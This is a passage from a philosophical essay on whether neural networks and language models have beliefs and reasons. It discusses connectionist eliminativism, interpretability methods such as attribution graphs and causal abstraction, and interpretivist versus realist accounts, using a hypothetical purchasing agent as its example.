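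Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would any number of networks trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. But Ramsey and colleagues argue that these networks share no projectable feature statable in terms of units and weights. For someone who studies them in those terms, the networks are only "a chaotically disjunctive set".

Egan answers this with a comparison to genetics, in which a kind that matters in one science can look arbitrary in the science below it. Geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle cell anemia. The gene's chemical structure may have no special importance in biochemistry, yet nobody thinks this shows that the gene does nothing.

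An interpretivist will look for the common feature in behavior. Networks A and B share one, since both give an output above 0.9 for "Dogs have fur". This feature is not very projectable, because the networks only classify a few propositions. A person who believes that dogs have fur will also expect hair on the sofa after a dog has slept there, and will doubt a photograph of a scaly dog. The belief predicts much more in a person because a person does much more, which has little to do with how the person or the network stores the information.

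Even if the networks share no kind, that does not by itself show that beliefs do not exist. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets without showing that there were no planets, whereas chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning was once supposed to release, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding which case beliefs would resemble is a judgment call. Stich later went further in *Do True Believers Exist?*. He suspected that when a theory is seriously wrong, our ordinary idea of reference does not settle whether its words refer to anything, so "there are no beliefs" may be neither true nor false. But he still thought that Clouseau's inference posed a problem, which an interpretivist has to deal with whether or not eliminativism is true.

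### Looking for separate states

A network like A might have separate states that are merely hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that someone inspecting the memory would struggle to find the sentence. Someone who knew the system could still erase it without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues concede that such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but reply that the critic has to give some reason to expect one. That reply was fair when nobody had found one.

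A more specific proposal is that a belief is a pattern of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and no other proposition produces quite that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues object that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern disappears with the next input. You may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking of it until today. They add that a person has many beliefs at once, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time.

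This objection has less force against the purchasing agent. Its belief that X is cheaper comes from this week's price list, and its aim of saving money comes from its instructions. The agent receives both as text, so we might expect to find the belief and the aim in its activations. One overall pattern can also contain several overlapping patterns, such as those for "cheap" and "clean". Egan sees no need for a single account of lasting beliefs and active ones, and notes that theories based on inner sentences do not have one either.

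Other critics identify a lasting belief with a disposition to produce a certain activation pattern, much as a dry sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water. Ramsey and colleagues reply that these dispositions are inseparable in Network A. When the network responds to one proposition, it also has dispositions to respond to others, and Ramsey and colleagues see no way to tell whether those other dispositions played a part in the response.

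Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, tried to refute this argument with a counterexample, a network of their own. They take the argument to assume that if two representations share the same units and connections, both must be active whenever either is. Egan describes the network as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

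It is easy to see how this could happen in a network with two input units and one output unit. Let the input (1, 1) mean that X is cheaper, let (1, −1) mean that X is cleaner, and let the weights be 2 and 1. The output is a score for X:

Only cheaper: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3

Only cleaner: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

Neither weight is specific to price or emissions, and the network uses both every time. If we change both weights to 1.5, the score for being cheaper is still 3, but the score for being cleaner drops to 0. This deletes what the network stored about emissions and keeps what it stored about price, much as Henry forgot only where his keys were. So the emissions information contributed nothing when X was only cheaper, even though the network used both weights.

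Defenders of the original argument replied to Forster and Saidel that no feature of their network is really both discrete and distributed. The same objection could be made here, since the weights are shared and what we deleted was a combination of weights. But a combination of weights is also a feature of the network, and engineers can change it. A more serious limitation is that every consideration present in the example contributes to the score. If X is both cheaper and cleaner, the patterns add up to (2, 0) and the score is 4, of which 3 comes from price and 1 from emissions. But in the version of Alice's story that matters, she has a desire that contributes nothing.

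### Folk psychology without an architecture

Egan, Bogdan and Dennett all deny that folk psychology implies anything about how the mind is built, but they disagree about what it does imply.

Egan accepts something close to propositional modularity and agrees that Network A has no separate part for each proposition, but she rejects the inference that a stored proposition has no causal role. A representation spread over many units can still have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument to the contrary. She also cites evidence that children can explain people's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, with no sign that they have views about how these states are realized. Adults agree about who believes what, even if some of them think that beliefs are made of "soulstuff".

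Bogdan presents a dilemma in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*. Propositional modularity might mean only that something in the head makes our talk of separate beliefs work, which no discovery about networks could contradict. Or it might mean that the mind's machinery is itself divided in the same way, but then there is no good evidence that ordinary people assume it. He considers introspection as possible evidence and finds that his own spontaneous thinking is mostly a stream of diffuse, half-formed ideas. If that revealed how the mind is built, he writes, "connectionism would win hands down." We also don't assume much about someone's inner workings when we say that he believes the sand is hot, since we could say the same of a small child or a chimpanzee.

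These replies are convincing about architecture, but they do not explain what makes it true that Alice went to see her assistant and not to send e-mail. Egan shows that both desires could be causes even if neither has its own place in the brain, but this is compatible with both being active every time. The evidence about children does not settle whether they assume that one desire can be active while another is idle. And the commitment that Bogdan regards as trivial is less so in Alice's case, because something has to distinguish a trip caused by one desire from a trip caused by both.

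Dennett's denial is more radical, because he holds that anything predictable from the intentional stance has beliefs. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, accepts that if Dennett is right, the argument from networks can't get started. Egan, by contrast, thinks that "she quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" gives a cause in the same way as "the fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". She would also deny beliefs to a robot like Peacocke's marionette, so she is not an interpretivist.

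Their disagreement is partly about what ordinary people assume. Stich complains that philosophers, himself included, had tried to settle this without the serious empirical work it would take.

### Clark's test and Stich's rejoinder

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to preserve the idea that individual beliefs are causes without looking for a separate inner state for each one. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark argues that describing something in sentences does not imply that it contains sentences, as descriptions of geology or cooking show. In his view, saying what someone believes comments on the skills of the whole person, and many inner systems may contribute to those skills without matching any belief.

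In the paper that Stich answered in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark proposed a two-step view he called dog-legged realism, after a path with a sharp bend. We first establish that someone is a genuine believer, which for Clark requires that she grasp the relevant concepts and have a conscious mental life. We then find out which of her beliefs caused an action by asking what would have happened without them. Suppose she sees a car crash and calls for an ambulance. She would not have called if she had not believed that there was a crash, but she would still have called if she had not believed that cats have fur. The belief about the crash was therefore a cause of the call and the belief about cats was not, even if the same weights store both.

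Stich replies with the case of Inspector Clouseau, which is like Amelie's trip to Chicago. Even if Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train, he might have reached the same conclusion without it by remembering that the hotel was closed. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. Stich adds that such cases are ordinary, because people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

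The rejoinder defeats the simple test. One could try to repair the test by asking whether Clouseau would have drawn the conclusion if he had lacked the belief about the train *and* his belief about the hotel had stayed idle. He would not have, so the test now gives the right answer. But this version assumes we already know what it means for a stored belief to stay idle, and Ramsey and colleagues say the idea makes no sense in a network like A. It does make sense in the two-weight network, because we can remove one contribution and keep the other. So whether the repair works depends on the network, and we may not be able to tell from behavior alone.

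Clark seems to have drawn a similar lesson. By the time he wrote *Associative Engines* (which Stich reviewed in 1994), he had rejected the idea that folk psychology needs beliefs and desires to be causes in any straightforward sense.

### What an interpretivist gives up

Interpretivists like Dennett reject one part of step 1, the claim that an attitude must be a separate inner state that is active on some occasions and idle on others. They can accept the rest. They can agree that attitudes have content, and that Henry might lose a single belief, since the best interpretation of him may change in just that respect. They can also agree that attitudes causally explain behavior, in the wide sense in which fragility explains why a glass broke. If they are right, we can learn that a network has no separate inner states of this kind and still say that it has beliefs.

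What the interpretivist has to accept depends on the details of Alice's case. If only the desire to see her assistant makes a difference to whether she goes, the interpretivist can name it as her reason, as in the two-by-two test. If either desire would have been enough, the interpretivist can look at more of what Alice does or would do. Suppose that Alice learns on the way that her assistant has gone home. She might stop, remember the e-mail and decide to go on after all, which would suggest that she had set out to see him. Or she might walk on without a pause. It would also matter whether she looks for him or turns on her computer when she arrives.

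But all this evidence might fit both desires equally well. Someone who accepts propositional modularity can say that the desire to send e-mail may still have played no part in Alice's going, even if no one could tell. The interpretivist has to say that Alice had two reasons, that either would have been enough, and that nothing makes one of them *the* reason for which she went. Ramsey and colleagues claim only that such questions typically have a determinate answer, so the interpretivist need not contradict common sense about most cases.

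Alice may say sincerely that she went to see her assistant and that the e-mail had nothing to do with it. An interpretivist treats this as further evidence about how to interpret her, and it may be enough to favor one reason. But the interpretivist must deny that Alice is reporting a hidden fact that would have existed even if everything she did or was disposed to do had fitted both reasons equally well. Egan can accept such a fact because, on her view, beliefs and desires are inner causes, and these might differ where behavior does not.

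## Whether looking inside a network settles its reason

If beliefs and desires are inner causes, as Egan thinks, engineers might learn why the purchasing agent chose X by examining its network. Ramsey and colleagues expected such a search to fail, because Network A stored each proposition across many weights and its hidden units had no natural interpretation. But Network A had only four hidden units, and a modern language model may store information differently. Even if engineers can find the mechanism behind an order, it may not settle what the agent's reason was.

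### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers usually call the hidden units of a language model neurons. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. In one image model, for example, a neuron was active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has too few for each concept to have its own. A concept then corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and researchers call a pattern with an intelligible meaning a feature.

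To find features, researchers train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here a is the list of activations, each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is the strength of that pattern on this input. Training penalizes both errors in the sum and the use of many patterns at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any input. Suppose "cheap" is the pattern (1, 1, 1, 0) across four neurons and "clean" is (0, 1, 1, 1). Activations of (1, 2, 2, 1) then contain "cheap" and "clean" at strength 1 each, while (2, 2, 2, 0) contains only "cheap", at strength 2.

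Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a dictionary of 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They built a replacement model in which features replace the neurons. They used this model to draw attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and the output for a single input. They pruned the weak connections and manually grouped features with related meanings.

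One input was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have memorized the answer, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin".

The researchers then tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave completions that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

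This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step about Texas. But Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps in the same computation. If someone asks whether the model said "Austin" because it had worked out the state or because it had memorized the answer, the best reply may be "both".

The method leaves much of the computation unexplained. The researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" for the differences. The graphs also do not explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one position in the text to another. If the purchasing agent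 never moved information from the emissions column to the point where it chose a supplier, the manager would want its attention patterns explained too.

Some of the tests are also less independent than they look, because the researchers often hold the earlier layers at their altered values during an intervention, which guarantees that effects there will agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to decompose whole models toward work with more immediate uses in safety. Engineers who examine the purchasing agent should expect a partial decomposition, although this shift does not show that a full one is impossible.

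### What single neurons do

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neurons themselves are mostly readable, which would make the dictionary unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit that first persuaded many researchers of superposition, and now thinks they misread it.

Cammarata's essay gives an estimate that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 percent of neurons have one main job if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's job expands during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages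 depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one considers.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They read these contributions with the J-lens, a tool that shows which concepts are present partway through a model's layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel, but it contributed "John" each time because the tool is called John the Ripper.

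Their result about facts is closer to the dispute over Network A. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the facts were distributed. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Ramsey and colleagues treated wide distribution and uninterpretable units as going together, whereas here the facts are distributed across units that are largely interpretable.

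*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as learned features do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports the opposite for AlexNet, an older image model, and attributes this to its distributed representations. The age of the model may matter, since Cammarata attributes much of the messiness in another early image model to design problems that later architectures fixed.

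*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, examined a model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons serve several unrelated functions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same level. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

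So Network A is a poor guide to the purchasing agent in one important respect. All four of Network A's hidden units took part every time, whereas if most of the agent's neurons contribute almost nothing to a given token, we can reasonably say that some of its stored information was idle then. However, a computation that needs 286,000 neurons per token is still widely spread, and a neuron that represents "cheap" does not amount to a belief that X is cheaper.

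### Testing an algorithm against a network

A readable neuron or feature is only one part of a network, and to explain an order, engineers need to know what procedure the parts carry out together. The standard way to test a proposed procedure is causal abstraction. Engineers write it as a simple algorithm, map parts of the network to the algorithm's variables, and check whether changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

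Three tiny networks each order from X whenever X is cheaper, cleaner or both. Let c be 1 if X is cheaper and 0 if not, and let e be 1 if X is cleaner and 0 if not. Each network has a price unit p and an emissions unit q, and it orders from X if p + q is more than 0.5.

| Network | p | q | p and q when X has both advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price first | c | max(0, e − c) | 1 and 0 |
| Emissions first | max(0, c − e) | e | 0 and 1 |
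| Side by side | c | e | 1 and 1 |

No test that only changes the offers can distinguish these networks, because they always place the same orders. An engineer who can change their internal values can easily tell them apart. If she sets p to zero and leaves q alone when X has both advantages, the price-first network stops ordering from X, while the other two continue. If she sets q to zero instead, only the emissions-first network stops.

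This is the repaired version of Clark's test, which removes one consideration while the other stays idle. In the price-first network, q stays at zero when the engineer switches off p, so the question has a clear meaning and answer.

Researchers usually copy values between runs instead of setting them to zero, which is called an interchange intervention. The engineer might run the price-first network once on an offer with neither advantage and once on an offer with both, then copy q from the second run into the first. An algorithm that checks emissions first would now order from X, because its emissions variable is 1 whenever X is cleaner, but the network doesn't order from X, because the value she copied was 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. At 100 percent, the algorithm counts as a correct abstraction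 of the network, at least for the swaps tested.

### Many explanations of one small network

The three networks were easy to tell apart because their units were labeled. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the usual tests without labels. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several procedures compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for an exhaustive search.

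They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. A neuron can have more than one reading because the gate it computes depends on where the cutoff between 0 and 1 is placed. Suppose a neuron's value is the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1, and values above the cutoff count as 1. The neuron computes "or" if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, but "and" if it is between 1 and 2.

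They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. This test was stricter because it used interchange interventions, but it still found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Altogether, the tiny network had 45,702 explanations that met the standards of one method or the other.

Not all of these conflicts should worry us. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network may contain two working copies of a procedure, and then both explanations are right, much as Alice may have had two desires that were each sufficient. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss.

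The researchers repeated the experiment with other logic gates and with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation either. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

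One result gives some reason to think the problem could be smaller in language models. When a network had to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further decline beyond four gates. A language model has to do far more with its neurons. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at that scale, but say that someone would have to show this.

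They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If it lets us predict and control a network, we may not care that other explanations would too. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) want explanations to be more than useful. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is well defined. Even so, two explanations could be equally faithful.

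The manager does not need a unique explanation. She asked whether the agent chose X for its price, so she can ignore any disagreement about where in the network the comparison happened. If price affected the choice and emissions did not, according to every explanation that survives testing, she has her answer. She has a problem only if, according to some of them, emissions affected the choice and price did not.

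### Mappings that fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such reversals are always possible if researchers may use any mapping. They prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must lead to different activations in every layer, and every output must be reachable from some activations in every layer. The network must be large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task.

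A rough example adds a third unit, r, to the price-first network. Its value is 0.01 when X is cleaner, and it has no effect on the order. When X has both advantages, the values of p, q and r are (1, 0, 0.01). When X is only cheaper, they are (1, 0, 0). Without r, these two states would be identical, so no mapping could label them differently. With r, a mapping can label the first state "emissions active, price idle" and the second "price active, emissions idle".

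The engineer starts from the first state and turns emissions "off". The emissions-first algorithm predicts that the agent will not order from X. The mapping can make this prediction correct by translating "emissions off, price idle" into the state (0, 0, 0.01), in which the agent does stop ordering from X. The test counts this as a success, but the engineer has really switched off the price unit. By choosing a convenient state for every combination of labels, one can make an emissions-first algorithm fit a price-first network perfectly.

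The mapping now performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform. It calculates the algorithm's output from the trace of the input, then finds a state that makes the network produce the same output. The list that matched a rock's atoms with a famous game had the same defect.

The experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. In one task, a network received two pairs of short number lists and had to determine whether the lists matched in both pairs or in neither. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible non-linear mapping and got an interchange accuracy of over 80 percent from untrained networks with random weights.

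They also used Pythia, a family of language models, to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm recorded the order of the names and picked the person who had not just acted. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, yet the flexible mapping reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models of every size.

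The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a modest number of examples or that it will work on new ones. One algorithm for the matching task stayed at about 50 percent accuracy even with the flexible mapping, perhaps because the mapping was still not powerful enough. But the perfect scores on untrained language models came from examples that were not used to fit the mappings, so they were not just memorized answers.

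The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, as most researchers do. In this study, linear mappings could rotate the space of activations but not bend it, which excludes the trick with r. The state with both advantages and the state with only the price advantage differ by 0.01, so swapping a rotated component of one into the other can change the network's state by at most 0.01, far too little to stop the order. With this restriction the test can fail again, so passing it is informative. In the experiments, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only on a Pythia model that had finished training and could do the task.

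A drawback of the restriction is that it assumes networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. In another experiment, two directions steered the model toward different tasks, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task. One could object that Hewitt optimized these directions to have such effects, so they may not reflect how the model normally represents anything. He replies that he sees no reason to call directions found by other common methods more natural, though he allows that someone might find a definition of naturalness that excludes his directions.

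This makes passing the linear test more informative than failing it. If a linear mapping from the agent's activations to a price-first algorithm works on new offers but fails on an untrained copy of the network, that is real evidence that the agent checks prices first. If the mapping fails on the agent itself, the agent might still check prices first but represent them in some other way. Engineers could allow more complicated mappings and penalize their complexity, as in the description-length test for real patterns. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Simple mappings also aren't always unique, since the 159 perfect mappings of the XOR network were all simple.

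### From mechanisms to attitudes

Suppose engineers agree that the agent compares prices first. They know its algorithm, but the manager still wants to know its reason. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a research program to close this gap. He argues that most current work identifies the concepts a system is using. But a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even identifying a whole proposition isn't enough, because it matters whether the system believes it, wants it or supposes it for the sake of argument.

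Chalmers's central challenge is "thought logging", or building systems that record all of an AI system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. The log would cover current attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, and lasting ones, which it would encode in its weights. He expects the categories of belief and desire to need refinement, and is willing to start with models, goals and probabilities, which even a thermostat might have in a simple form.

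He places the program in the tradition of radical interpretation, but prefers Lewis's version to Davidson's. Davidson's interpreter has only behavior as evidence, while Lewis's has all the physical facts about a person named Karl and has to work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody has ever had all the physical facts about a human being, but engineers come close with a language model because they can read every weight and activation.

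A thought log of Tuesday's order might show that the agent believed X was cheaper, believed X was cleaner, wanted to save money and wanted to cut emissions. The manager would still face Davidson's original problem of determining which of these attitudes the agent acted on. To settle that, the log would also have to record which entries led to other entries and to the order.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that findings about a network's internals can even produce the list. Researchers typically write down what a belief does, then look for an inner state that does the same. They mainly use a probe, a small separate network that learns to predict some property of a sentence from the model's activations. For example, it might learn to label "China is bigger than the Vatican" true and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" false.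 If it succeeds, researchers infer that the model represents truth. But an early probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. A probe that handles both might still be detecting something closely related to truth instead, such as what experts widely believe.

Their deeper objection is that an inner state might meet all the usual conditions for belief without being a belief. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, and the accepted claim still guides action, fits together with other claims and turns up in many domains. Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, from acceptance, which depends on what is at stake. The purchasing agent might use the price list without question for a hundred boxes, but check it against a second source before ordering a million. Finding this out requires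 changing the size of the order and observing what the agent does.

The same problem arises with intentions. When a language model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find features for the word it plans to end on. They also find that a rival ending it doesn't choose influences the line. This mechanism fits two interpretations. The model may never have been committed to its plan, or it may have been committed in the way human planners are. Friedman and Duede point out that human planners keep a Plan B in mind, and that this affects how they carry out Plan A.

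They support the general point with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark using an electric field. Scientists had mapped how these fish respond to signals applied across the whole body. Then they watched the fish catch prey and realized that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, whereas prey produce signals in a small area. They discovered a filtering mechanism in the fish's nervous system only after they applied these localized signals.

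The argument is right about where labels come from. Lindsey and colleagues could call a group of features "Texas" only because of the texts in which those features were active and their effect on the model's output. If nothing about the agent's conduct connected a feature with money, we would have no grounds for saying that it represented price. But this doesn't show that behavior is enough. Our three small networks behave identically, and a difference between them appears only when someone intervenes on their units. Friedman and Duede do not deny that such work has value, though they expect it to provide the smaller part of the explanation. Engineers can also record activations while they vary the context, so they can use both behavioral and internal evidence.

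### An order that either reason would have produced

Suppose the purchasing agent is a full language model that gives the "either suffices" result, and the engineer wants to know why it ordered from X on Tuesday. To find out, she first has to label its features. She varies the currency, the wording and the order of the list, and keeps only the features that follow the actual prices or emissions. She rejects a feature that responds to the word "discount", because it also responds when an expensive supplier advertises one.

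Next she reruns Tuesday's order and suppresses the price features while holding the emissions features at their original values. If the agent no longer chooses X, and suppressing the emissions features makes no difference, the manager has a good answer that behavior alone could not have established. The agent chose X because it was cheaper, even though it would have chosen X for its emissions if the price had been higher.

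She may find instead that both groups are active and that the agent still chooses X when she suppresses either one. The agent may then have acted on both considerations, or it may have acted on price and kept emissions in reserve, ready to take over if the price features were suppressed. To separate these possibilities, she can check the probability the agent gives to X. If suppressing the emissions features lowers it from 0.99 to 0.90, emissions contributed something on Tuesday, although the agent would have chosen X anyway. If it stays at 0.99, emissions were probably in reserve. But in a large network many features will have a slight effect, and no experiment can determine how large an effect must be before a consideration counts as one of the agent's reasons.

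Active emissions features might not express a desire. The agent may only have registered a figure in its input, as it registers the supplier's address. Here the engineer has to examine the agent's behavior again, for example by leaving the emissions data out of some offers and seeing whether the agent asks for them.

An interpretivist can use these inner tests as evidence of what the agent would do in other situations. But this doesn't help her distinguish the price-first and side-by-side networks, which behave identically unless someone switches off a unit. If she counted what an altered agent does as part of the behavior to be interpreted, almost any fact about inner workings would show up in "behavior" of some kind, and she could hardly claim to be neutral about them. If she excludes altered agents, she has to say that the two networks choose X for the same reasons, although the emissions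 unit was at zero in one of them.

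## Whether reasons predict what language models do

An interpretivist who doesn't want to look inside the purchasing agent has to rely on how well beliefs and desires predict its behavior. Researchers can test this on real language models. The results depend partly on which character's behavior they count, since the same weights can produce many characters, and partly on how much they trust a model's self-reports.

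### A new name for Robespierre

Instead of ascribing beliefs to a language model, we can treat it as something like a library, which passes on what people have written and has no attitudes of its own. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has defended a view of this kind. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call it bibliotechnism and defend it before raising a problem for it.

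An obvious difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald begin their answer with a photocopier that copies a page about Shakespeare by accident. The words on the copy still refer to the poet, because a causal chain leads back to an author who meant him. A simple program that swaps names might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has thought of it before, but it is meaningful because its words and structure come from human text. They argue that a language model's new sentences can get their meaning in a similar way, since a model that learned from gibberish would presumably write gibberish.

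Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

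A defender of the library view could look for a person whose intentions give the name its reference. One candidate is the person who wrote the prompt, but a program that generates random text might produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is a better candidate, but they worry that a reader would just as easily understand words the wind had blown into the sand, even though those words mean nothing.

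A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. It also helps predict how the model will answer further questions about her. If interpretivism is true, the success of this explanation is direct evidence that the model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretivism should become more confident that language models have attitudes.

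How much more confident someone should become depends on their starting probabilities. Suppose they give interpretivism a probability of 0.4. If interpretivism is true, the example raises the probability that models have intentions from 0.5 to 0.9. If it is false, the probability stays at 0.1. The overall probability that models have intentions then rises from 0.26 to 0.42, which is a real change but leaves the matter open.

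The intention also needs more testing. Most of what GPT-4 wrote about Marion Starlight also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. An interpreter could restart the conversation a hundred times from the end of the description and ask who she is. If the model always answered "Robespierre", that would support the ascription, but if it answered "Saint-Just" in thirty of the runs, it probably had nobody definite in mind when it wrote the description.

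### The weights, the conversation or the character

Murray Shanahan, a British computer scientist, has made a similar point about the game of twenty questions. His paper *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) warned against saying that a bare language model knows or believes things. Someone who asks who first walked on the Moon wants a fact about the world, but the model only calculates which words are likely to come next in a text of that kind. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued that we can use everyday words like "know" and "believe" for the character the system is playing, as long as we don't confuse the character with the system.

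In their version of twenty questions, the model says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If we regenerate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, and each will fit its earlier answers. A person who plays honestly has one object in mind from the start, but the model is more like an improvising actor who has not yet decided what the character is thinking of.

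A reason could belong to at least three different things. Suppose two companies use agents with the same weights to buy boxes, and one tells its agent to save money while the other tells its agent to cut emissions. Taken together, the agents' orders show no steady preference for low prices or low emissions, but each company can predict its own agent quite well. The weights are disposed to follow either instruction, which is not the same as desiring cheap boxes.

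The conversation, or thread, is a better candidate, and Chalmers favors it. It contains the instructions and the offers, so it includes most of what we need to predict the next order. Even a thread with a single order can show a pattern, because engineers can rerun it with other offers.

A character can extend beyond one thread or take up only part of it. The same helpful assistant appears in millions of conversations, while a villain may appear in one paragraph of a story the assistant is writing. We can interpret different candidates for different purposes. The manager wants to predict what her agent will order next, so she should interpret the thread. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know what its characters do across many threads.

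In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein draw a related distinction. They think questions about representation mainly concern the language model, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot that companies build on it. They find the evidence for representation quite strong. For example, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

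They are less sure about action. A system with beliefs and desires needs robust dispositions to act, and they ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find its behavior in games suggestive but not decisive. Long tasks now provide a better test than short games. It is hard to predict an agent that pursues one plan through hundreds of steps, and finds a new route whenever something blocks the old one, without ascribing some goal to it, though several goals may fit the same plan.

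### Why animals are easier to interpret

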